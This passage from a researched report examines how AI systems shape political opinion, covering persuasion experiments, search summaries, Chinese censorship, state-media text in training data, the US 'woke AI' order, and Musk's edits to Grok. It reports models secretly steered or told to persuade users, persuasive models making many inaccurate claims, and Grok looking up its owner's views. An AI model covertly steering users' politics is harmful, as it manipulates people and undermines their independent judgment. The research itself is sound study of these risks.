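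The audit is better evidence about the models as newsroom tools, but even there the danger depends on who checks the output. Google's Discover feed now puts AI-written headlines on publishers' stories. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *The identity crisis coming for news SEO*, Discover put "US reverses foreign drone ban" on a PCMag article that reported the opposite. A PCMag editor could have stopped that headline if it had been drafted in the newsroom, but had no chance to stop it before it appeared in the feed.

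### What a repeat would need

Nobody can rerun the audit exactly through Anthropic, because Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Sonnet 3.7 as retired since 19 February 2026. Researchers could easily substitute newer models, but the results might well differ. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) evaluates a newer type of product favourably, but for summaries rather than headlines.

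The Springfield story would be a poor test for newer models. Their training text probably contains hundreds of articles debunking it, so they could correct the claim from memory without reading the article closely. A better test would use stories that broke after the models' knowledge cutoff.

The audit would also need false claims from both left and right, to distinguish correcting a falsehood from taking a side. Some stories should contain no falsehoods, to show whether models cast doubt on true statements. Annotators should score the journalists' and AI headlines mixed together, without knowing which is which. Reporting the results by prompt wording as well as by model would show whether asking for an "unbiased" headline makes a difference.

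A second measure of slant would also help. *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) tests nine models on both labelling the politics of news articles and writing news text, to see whether a model that looks centrist in one task also looks centrist in the other.

Auditing headlines in other languages would require rebuilding much of the scoring, because the keywords and the language model behind the left-right scale are both English. German newspapers can distance themselves from a claim by changing the verb "ist" to "sei", without any word for "claim" or "false" in the headline. An auditor would have to decide whether that counts as an implicit correction, a neutral report or a failure. The scale also reflects American coverage of an American candidate, so it would be of little use for parties in Japan or India.

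Labelling headlines in another language is possible. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted 63,926 Chinese headlines into five levels, from plain description to several kinds of manipulation at once, and its labels for the key features agreed closely with a reference set. The two most intense levels included 6.8% of headlines from Xinhua, the state news agency, but 17.2% of those from Jingchu Net. An AI headline could look calm next to one outlet's headlines and sensational next to another's, so a repeat of the audit would need to compare AI headlines with those from a range of local outlets.

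The audit may also have to test a different task. *Building LLMs?* (Popken and Raman, 2026) draws on interviews with 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries. Journalists in South Africa told the researchers that they use AI mostly for research and for formulaic stories, such as match reports and articles based on press releases. In such newsrooms, the greater risk to political news may come from AI turning a government press release into an article, which a test of headlines would not cover.

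## Experiments on readers: opinions, knowledge and choice of sources

Randomised experiments can show whether AI output changes what readers think. Researchers randomly assign people to use an AI system or do something else, such as a web search, so any later difference between the groups very probably comes from the AI. Most experiments on politics use assistants that researchers have told to persuade people. Far fewer test AI summaries or the answers people get when they simply ask a question.

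### Assistants with a hidden lean

In an early study of writing tools, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that people who wrote with an assistant that favoured one opinion tended to move towards that opinion. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) examined whether chatbots have a similar effect on political views. They had 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, chat with GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions gave the model a liberal lean for one group and a conservative lean for another, while a third group used it without a partisan instruction. None of the participants knew that the model might be biased.

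In one task, participants learned about obscure policies, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. Four in five began by asking what the policy was, much as they would ask a search engine. Participants rated their support on a seven-point scale before and after the chat. Compared with people who used the neutral model, Democrats who talked to the conservative model came to support conservative policies more, and Republicans who talked to the liberal model came to support them less.

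In the other task, participants played a mayor who had to divide money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They drafted a budget, discussed it with the model and submitted a final version. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety's share by 6.6 percentage points on average and raised education's by 5. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 points and raised that of veterans' services by 5.5. These are changes from each person's draft to their final budget, and all four differed significantly from the changes in the neutral group.

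The biased models used much the same rhetorical techniques as the neutral one. They differed mainly in framing, with the conservative model stressing citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices and the liberal one stressing a more equitable society. Framing may therefore account for much of their influence, though the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the advice itself.

The neutral model also shifted participants from both parties to the left on policies that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing, and the liberal model shifted them no further. The experiment used one old model and measured opinions only immediately after the chat.

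### Assistants told to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran much larger experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025 they collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models and rated the statement again. The researchers had told the model to argue for one side. A control group had no such conversation.

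On average, the models moved opinion 9.4 points towards the side they argued for, compared with the control group. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved it by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues varied many features of the models to see what made them more persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
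|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different further training | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

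The last row contradicts the common fear that AI will sway people by tailoring its arguments to each of them. The second row matters more for news, because most people who read a summary don't argue with it. The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than the messages, which implies that a 200-word message alone moved opinion by about 7 points. In earlier American experiments, reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues had far more participants, so they could more easily detect a difference of three points.

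The most persuasive models made many factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But claims were less accurate when there were more of them. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a model that combined every persuasive feature would move opinion by 15.9 points. In the conditions closest to that model, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

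When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims than a sign that falsehoods persuade better than facts.

Hause Lin and colleagues studied support for candidates instead of policies. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, a brief chat with an AI moved potential voters in the United States, Canada and Poland towards the candidate they liked less. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* compares the two projects and reports that in both, the models persuaded people more by making many factual claims than by psychological manipulation. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* that in many cases the chatbots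 were more persuasive than television advertisements.

Newer experiments go beyond opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers told chatbots to persuade people to sign real British petitions, such as one from the Woodland Trust on protecting trees, without revealing this aim. The chatbots succeeded. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that chatbots were more persuasive than expert human persuaders.

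All these participants had volunteered for a study, usually for pay, and talked about a subject the researchers had chosen. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through such dense political conversations in everyday life. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines real conversations and classifies 89.5% of users' political messages as seeking information, writing or working with documents. A person who asks Claude to explain a tax form may still be influenced by a slant in the answer, but Claude isn't trying to persuade them.

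### Summaries on a search page

AI summaries are closer to what most people see. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that emphasised benefits, others had one that emphasised harms, and the control group's had none.

People's attitudes moved towards the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to take someone from the middle of the control group to roughly the 60th percentile. Support for related policies fell by a similar amount after a summary about harms but barely changed after one about benefits. The difference between these two effects was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

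Summaries about harms also changed attitudes more when they appeared at the top of the page than in the middle. Google puts most of its AI Overviews at the top, so that is the more realistic condition. Summaries about benefits had the most influence on people who knew little about the issue or who trusted AI more. People who already use AI for news tend to trust it, so they may be easier to influence than the average participant, though Xu and colleagues did not test that group separately.

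People are also poor judges of how much a summary has influenced them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied 278 people who read Amazon's AI summaries of product reviews. Participants said they preferred customers' own reviews, but they often underestimated how much the AI summaries had swayed them. The study was about shopping rather than politics, but it is a reason to distrust surveys that ask voters whether a chatbot influenced them.

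A summary can also leave readers less informed without changing their opinions. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) had some participants read a news article and others read a version that AI systems had rewritten 100 times in succession. Readers of the original answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the final version. The two groups' support for the policy in the article did not differ significantly. The main facts survived the rewriting, but supporting details and attributions disappeared. Nobody would deliberately rewrite an article 100 times, but an assistant's summary of an AI-written page about an AI-written press release is already the third AI-written version.

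### What people learn

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, compared chatbots with web search in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 1,147 people in the UK researched political subjects, including immigration and climate change, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine. Before and after, they rated 16 statements, half true and half false, on a seven-point scale.

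The chatbot users and the searchers both came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by almost the same amount. The chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for the searchers.

The evidence that chatbots and search are equal is a little weaker than Luettgau and colleagues suggest. They decided in advance to treat a difference smaller than 0.05 on their scale as negligible. They estimated a difference of 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. To show that the two methods are equal, the whole interval would have to lie between −0.05 and 0.05, but it extends past both limits. The average gain from research was 0.26, so chatbots could still be ahead by half of that gain or behind by a third of it, though a large disadvantage for chatbots looks unlikely.

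Researching a subject also moved people's political views towards the progressive side, as much with web search as with chatbots. A shift in opinion alone therefore doesn't prove that AI has manipulated people, since Google produced the same shift.

In a separate experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen view or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction changed people's beliefs more than ordinary GPT-4o did. This is hard to reconcile with Hackenburg and colleagues' results, even though Kobi Hackenburg and Christopher Summerfield worked on both studies. The tasks may explain the difference. Luettgau's participants had a subject to research and could ask what they liked, whereas Hackenburg's faced a model that argued for a single statement. The comparisons also differed, because Luettgau's control group used an ordinary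 chatbot and Hackenburg's had no persuasive conversation.

American results are similar. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people to answer questions about crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with Google or without help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and about as much as Google users. BallotBot, the chatbot that drew on California's official voter guide, did better than an ordinary digital guide.

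By contrast, *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People who learned about a topic from AI summaries developed shallower knowledge than people who followed web links, even when the core facts were the same. The topics were everyday ones, such as gardening and scams. In one experiment, participants wrote advice based on what they had learned, and 1,501 other people rated it without knowing where it came from. The raters found the advice from AI users less helpful and less trustworthy (infoDOCKET, 2025). Yun told New Mexico State University, where he works, that traditional search forces people to compare sources, while a summary does the comparing for them.

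Both sets of results can be right because the experiments tested different things. Participants can rate a statement as true or false by recognising it, but to write advice they need to understand how the facts fit together. A voter who has read an AI summary of a pension reform could probably say correctly that the new pension age is 67, but might find it harder to explain why the unions object. The Committee's comment on voters forming opinions independently seems to require that kind of understanding, and nobody has yet run Melumad and Yun's test on political news.

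### Which topics and views people reach

The best experiment on what people go on to read is reported in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which studied 37,561 readers who searched the Washington Post's website between 1 October and 7 November 2024, a period that included the US presidential election. All searched the same archive, but about 11,000 also saw an AI answer above the results, with links to up to five articles.

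People with AI answers searched 29% more often and encountered a wider range of topics. The effective number of topics per reader, which works like the effective number of sources in a chatbot's citations, rose from 4.6 to 5.6. Yet readers also had more in common, as the share who encountered any of the most widely read topics rose from 37% to 55%. This counts against the worry that AI search will isolate people from one another in the "filter bubbles" that the writer Eli Pariser described in 2011.

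Much of the gain depends on counting an answer as read whenever it appeared on the screen. When only the articles people opened are counted, the widely read topics reached 35% of readers with AI answers and 37% without them, and individual readers' topics were not significantly more varied. Lee and colleagues also inferred each answer's topics from the articles it cited, not from its text.

The effect on clicks was milder than on Google. After a search, readers with AI answers were 21 percentage points less likely to click an ordinary result, but 14 points more likely to open an article that the answer cited. Because they searched more, they opened 6% more articles in total. These readers were already on the Post's site, where every link led to a Post article. Google's Overviews draw on many publishers, so extra searches there may benefit Google without helping any publisher.

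The experiment measured topics rather than viewpoints, so someone could read about immigration, housing and Ukraine from a single political angle and still score well. There is much less evidence on whether conversational search leads people to look for views they already hold. Xu and colleagues cite research in which an opinionated model reinforced its users' views and deepened their biases. Luettgau and colleagues found that a model told to agree with its users did not change their beliefs more than an ordinary one, but their participants had a set task and a few minutes. Neither result is much evidence about partisans who ask the same assistant about politics every evening for a year and can phrase each question to get the answer they want.

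### From one reader to a country

Researchers can estimate how far AI could move a whole country's opinion by multiplying the share of people it reaches by its average effect on each of them. If AI moves opinion by 2 points on a 100-point scale among the 9% who use it for news, the average shift across the country is 0.09 × 2 = 0.18 points.

Both numbers, for reach and for effect, could be higher. Luettgau and colleagues estimate that up to 13% of eligible voters in the UK used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice before the 2024 election, and 57% of people in the Reuters Institute's survey had seen an AI search answer in the past week. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 points immediately after a conversation. If about 39% of that effect, the middle of their range, lasted for a month, 3.7 points would remain.

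| Share of people reached | Effect of 2 points | Effect of 3.7 points | Effect of 9.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 13% | 0.26 | 0.48 | 1.22 |
| 57% | 1.14 | 2.11 | 5.36 |

The bottom right figure is not a realistic forecast, because reaching it would require more than half of the population to have a nine-minute conversation about the same issue with a model arguing for the same side.

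A more plausible estimate for search summaries uses the effect Xu and colleagues found, a quarter of a standard deviation. If opinions on a pension reform have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is about 6 points. If one in ten of the people who see AI search answers looks up the reform, the summaries reach 5.7% of the public, and the average shift across the public is about 0.36 points. This assumes that every summary leans the same way and that the effect found for health issues would be the same for pensions.

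Even a small effect on votes could decide a close race, though it would matter little in a landslide. In an electorate of five million, the 9% who use AI for news would be 450,000 people. If AI led 2 in every 100 of them to switch from one candidate to the other, 9,000 people would switch. The margin would change by 18,000 votes, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

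An average can also hide large effects. If an assistant moved half its users 5 points to the left and the other half 5 points to the right, the national average would not change, though the assistant would have influenced every user. An election forecaster could ignore such an assistant, but freedom of thought belongs to each person separately, so the unchanged average would not show whether it had been affected.

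These sums leave out time and competition. Experiments measure one conversation, but people may use the same assistant for years, and small shifts might add up or fade between uses. Competing messages from campaigns and newspapers would also cancel out some of the effect.

### Do warnings help?

Noticing a slant may not protect readers from it. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54% of those who used a biased model recognised the bias, but the model seemed to influence them as much as those who did not. The groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a modest difference. People who said they knew more than most about AI were somewhat less affected, though only on some measures.

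In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, nearly 95% of the people who saw an "AI" label believed it, but the messages changed their views about as much as messages labeled as written by a human. On average, the messages shifted opinion by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale.

A warning about motives works better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed housing or other political questions with GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5, instructed to change participants' minds. Some participants first read a short warning that AI can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in opinion by about 48%, without significantly lowering general trust in AI.

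That figure depends on the method of calculation, however. Orchinik and Rand worked out the percentage cut for each topic and then combined the percentages. In points, people who saw no warning changed by about 8, and the warning reduced that change by about 2, so the cut was closer to a quarter. Some of the 8 points may not be persuasion, because the model usually argued against the participant's first answer, and people who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones the second time. A warning that revealed which side the model would take worked no better than the general one.

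Warnings about political bias can also make a chatbot less persuasive when it has been told to argue truthfully. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief they held that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some participants read that the model's training data favoured the other party. One version of the warning also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

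People who saw the stronger warning changed their minds 28% less than people who saw none. Among those who had firmly held the mistaken belief, 34% abandoned it without a warning and 22% with one. Participants who had seen the warning also wrote more, argued more with ChatGPT and trusted AI less afterwards. A warning that helps people resist a biased assistant can therefore also make them resist a correct one, and a politician who calls ChatGPT biased could make his supporters harder to correct. A general warning about what AI can do is safer than an unsupported accusation that a particular system is partisan.

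### Influence or interference?

The size of a shift in opinion does not by itself show whether an influence interferes with freedom of thought. Shaheed's four factors (consent, concealment, unequal power and harm) mostly concern how an influence works, while an experiment measures only its effect. A secret instruction that moved readers by one point could be interference, even though a well-argued editorial that moved them by 10 points would be legitimate persuasion. On Alegre and Shull's view, a secret instruction could be interference even if it moved nobody.

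Experiments with hidden instructions come closest to the case of the businessman who secretly tells his assistant to favour a candidate. The petition study hid the model's purpose. Fisher and colleagues hid its politics, but told participants afterwards and let them withdraw. Their results make it hard to dismiss hidden steering as harmless, because it changed decisions even among people who opposed the model's politics. These results could also help to show likely harm under the EU's AI Act.

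The way the models persuade people supports the opposite conclusion. If AI changes minds mainly by giving people facts, it engages their reason instead of bypassing it. Someone who reads a claim about housing costs can doubt it, check it or ask for a source, which nobody can do with a drug or a subliminal image. O'Callaghan and colleagues suggest that any influence must be accessible to reasoned thought, a rule that would seem to allow this kind of persuasion.

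In practice, a reader may not have time to check the claims. Twenty-two claims in a nine-minute conversation is about one every 25 seconds, and if three in ten are inaccurate, she would have to find six or seven errors. She can judge any one claim, but not all of them at that speed. A human debater can do the same on a smaller scale, and the law treats that as speech. The case for interference with freedom of thought is stronger when someone has trained a model to persuade, knows that this has made it less accurate and doesn't tell users what it is for.

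The neutral model in Fisher and colleagues' experiment is probably a better guide to everyday news than the biased ones. It had no partisan instruction, and participants used it to learn about policies, yet it shifted the opinions of both parties' supporters in the same direction. Its answers may have been slanted, or the facts alone may have been persuasive. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving another group a balanced briefing approved by experts from both parties and comparing the shifts in opinion.

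## Case reports: governments, owners and campaigns that steer what AI says

Researchers wrote the secret instructions in the experiments on hidden bias, but outside the laboratory, governments, company owners and political campaigns have reasons to influence what AI tells people.

### What Chinese models won't discuss

China steers its chatbots by law. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. A company whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before launch. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. Companies censor their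 own services under the regulator's rules, as they already did on social media.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

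Some answers were worse than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another answered a question about internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. Pan and Xu treat such answers as a sign of censorship, but a model may also give false answers when its training data contains little about a subject.

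The Chinese models refused less in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between them and the American models. They should have refused far less in English if the cause were their training text rather than an order from the state, since censors have kept much of the relevant material off the Chinese internet. The gap also narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive questions, whereas models that were simply less capable would do badly on every subject. ChatGLM, the only one of the four that predates the rules, refused least, though its academic origins may explain that.

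Deliberate compliance with the law is therefore the most likely explanation, though Pan and Xu stress that they have not proved it. Their 60% figure is not an estimate of how often BaiChuan refuses political questions in general, because they drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had deleted from social media. Censorship can still affect harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rocks nearby carry inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

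Other countries' models withhold political information too. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in the six official UN languages. Models from all three groups refused some questions or left out important facts, mostly in ways that suited the provider's home audience.

Censorship can also cross borders. Developers often build a small model by training it on the output of a larger one, a process called distillation. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* describes research by Naseh and colleagues in which models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 inherited its censorship. Someone in Brazil could therefore use a local app that avoids discussing Tiananmen Square even though its developer never chose to censor it.

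### State media in the training text

Governments can also influence models they do not regulate. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long passages that matched articles scripted or promoted by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language collection, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning some political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so filtering out those sites would leave most of the copied text.

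To test whether this text could change a model's answers, the team then took Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese in its training text, and trained it further on scripted news articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version with the most extra training answered that China was a democracy.

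Adding a batch of articles at the end of training probably has more effect than mixing them into billions of other documents from the start. Waight and colleagues therefore also looked for signs of influence in commercial models. They asked GPT-3.5 questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English, then had nine research assistants judge which answer in each pair was more favourable to the Chinese government. The research assistants chose the Chinese-language answer 75% of the time, but only about half the time when the questions had nothing to do with China. Across 37 countries, commercial models also tended to describe governments more favourably in the national language where the press was less free.

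These comparisons show the direction of the influence much better than its size, because an answer counts as "more favourable" whether it contains one positive adjective or a page of praise. Messing, a co-author of the paper, repeated the main studies on current models and found that every model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

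This influence didn't require anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic to know about it, or Beijing to plan it. Waight and colleagues believe it has so far been "indirect and unintentional", but they warn that governments now have a reason to do it on purpose.

### The American order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful when users want facts and to be neutral, nonpartisan tools. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

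The second condition would forbid much of what the businessman in the earlier example did to secretly favour a candidate. However, the order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said that DEI was the main target, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

The government's stated reason is that agencies need reliable answers free from "harmful ideological biases or social agendas". The White House budget office's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025) turned the order into contract terms and dropped the reference to DEI. Sellers must provide basic documents about the model and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for the model's standing instructions, its results on bias tests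 and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government, but should avoid demanding its internal parameters. A seller that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

In October 2026 the Pentagon gave its buyers standard contract wording to carry out the order (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). By contrast, the final clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and asks for "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had objected to parts of the GSA's draft, including those principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

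But Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government may still run automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. A company could once have disputed what "unbiased" meant, but it would struggle to dispute the results of a test whose criteria the government can change.

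The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) predicted that the executive order would make companies conform to the administration's ideology and would degrade access to information online. R Street, a think tank that supports the administration's light-touch approach to AI, also saw a risk of government overreach. Lawfare's *Evaluating the "Woke AI" Executive Order* raises the question of whether the order is a lawful use of the government's buying power or a violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

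*Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, an Associated Press story carried by WCCB Charlotte, likened the order to China's approach. The aims are similar, but China's rules cover chatbots that the public uses, while the American order covers only what agencies buy, and a company can turn down the contract. The order would affect the public if a company changed the single model it sells to everyone. Critics plausibly argue that companies have a motive to do this, but that isn't evidence that the answers any voter gets have changed.

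The government can also apply pressure through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. The FTC has issued a statement on companies that might distort AI answers for ideological reasons. According to The New Republic, a left-wing magazine critical of the administration, the statement's only example concerned a paper by someone at Anthropic, while Elon Musk's company xAI appeared once, in a footnote about advertising. Readers can check this in the statement itself. If the government pursues only companies it dislikes, other companies may learn to agree with it.

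### What Elon Musk changed in Grok

Grok answers questions in its own app and on X, the social network that Musk owns. Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, controls Grok partly through a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Editing these instructions takes minutes and can change Grok's answers immediately.

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing the prompts, which let outsiders see many of the later changes.

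That summer Musk publicly complained about Grok's politics. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite subject of his (New England Public Media, 2025). In early July xAI told Grok to assume that the media's viewpoints were biased. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then cited the conservative Heritage Foundation in answering that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

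The New York Times measured the change by asking different versions of Grok the same 41 political questions. By 11 July, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mainly on government and the economy, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (FlowingData, 2025). Musk could clearly change Grok's politics, but not very precisely.

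heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* describes one break in the shift to the right, just after Grok had posted praise of Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's explanation for the name was that Grok, when asked for its surname, had searched the web and found a viral joke about itself.

Simon Willison, an independent researcher, found that Grok 4 quietly looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, as Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) reports. xAI agreed that a truth-seeking AI should not form its views this way. It added an instruction, quoted by The Decoder (2025), that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

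This is the closest real case to the businessman's steered assistant, but Musk announced some of the changes to millions of followers, and anyone could read the published prompts. Most people who asked Grok about an election would have seen neither. Grok's search for Musk's posts was less visible, but xAI's account suggests that the model did this without being told to, in which case no one intended it.

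These cases came to light partly because Musk talks about what he is doing. An owner who adjusted a model's further training without disclosing it would leave far less evidence, so the many reports about Grok don't show that other companies steer their models less.

### Grok and GPT in the midterms

Testing a model's outputs can reveal a political lean, but not who put it there. On 21 October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American races, three times each, telling them to name one candidate and not to hedge. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reported that Grok chose Republicans in 92% of races and GPT chose Democrats 97% of the time.

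Those percentages leave out refusals and choices of other candidates. The counts in a Taiwanese report, 蕃新聞's *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026), allow a fuller comparison:

| Out of 1,437 answers each | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Republican | 952 (66%) | 29 (2%) |
| Chose the Democrat | 86 (6%) | 1,082 (75%) |
| Refused | 375 (26%) | 313 (22%) |
| Chose someone else or gave another answer | 24 (2%) | 13 (1%) |

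GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

Few voters would have seen these answers, though. The researchers used the interface for software developers, and OpenAI objected that this did not reflect ChatGPT. When the researchers asked the same question in the ChatGPT and Grok apps, both apps refused to answer.

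Grok's sources may explain much of its lean. Its searches brought up a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and posts on X in 41%. When the researchers switched off web search and listed the candidates by name, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Because they made both changes at once, the test can't show which one led to the refusals.

Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the researchers also found extra hidden instructions in some of the requests to Grok. These raise the suspicion of steering, but Grok's 92% lean doesn't prove that Musk ordered it, because GPT leaned even more strongly, at 97%, and no one has shown that OpenAI intended that.

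Vice President JD Vance has warned that the people who build AI will push their politics into every answer. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, replies that Vance makes a possible exception for Elon Musk, the one owner who has been caught doing it. The risk Vance describes is real, and Musk is the best-documented example of it.

### Campaign advertisements and foreign operations

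Campaigns rarely control an AI assistant, but they can use AI to make persuasive material. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026) cites Poynter's count for the 2026 midterms. The total was more than 3,000 times that of 2024, partly because the 2024 total was so small, at about $60,000 or less. About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with Republicans. The $187 million covers promoting the ads, not making them, and doesn't show how many votes they changed.

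Some campaigns used AI only in place of stock footage, while others made deepfakes, including one of a Texas Senate candidate delivering an invented monologue. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, October 2026) reports on 220 videos that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found by 11 October. More than 70% did not disclose the use of AI. The true share may be higher, because convincing unlabelled videos are harder to find than labelled ones.

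Foreign operations hide both who is speaking and how they made the material. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian campaign and an Iranian one (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, October 2026). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread so far that officials denied them.

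The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. The operators' AI-written social media comments seem to have drawn little attention. In both campaigns, the traditional methods, such as the fake research centre and the fake journalists, appear to have achieved more than the mass-produced text. This fits the economics of propaganda, since AI makes comments almost free to produce but doesn't get people to read them.

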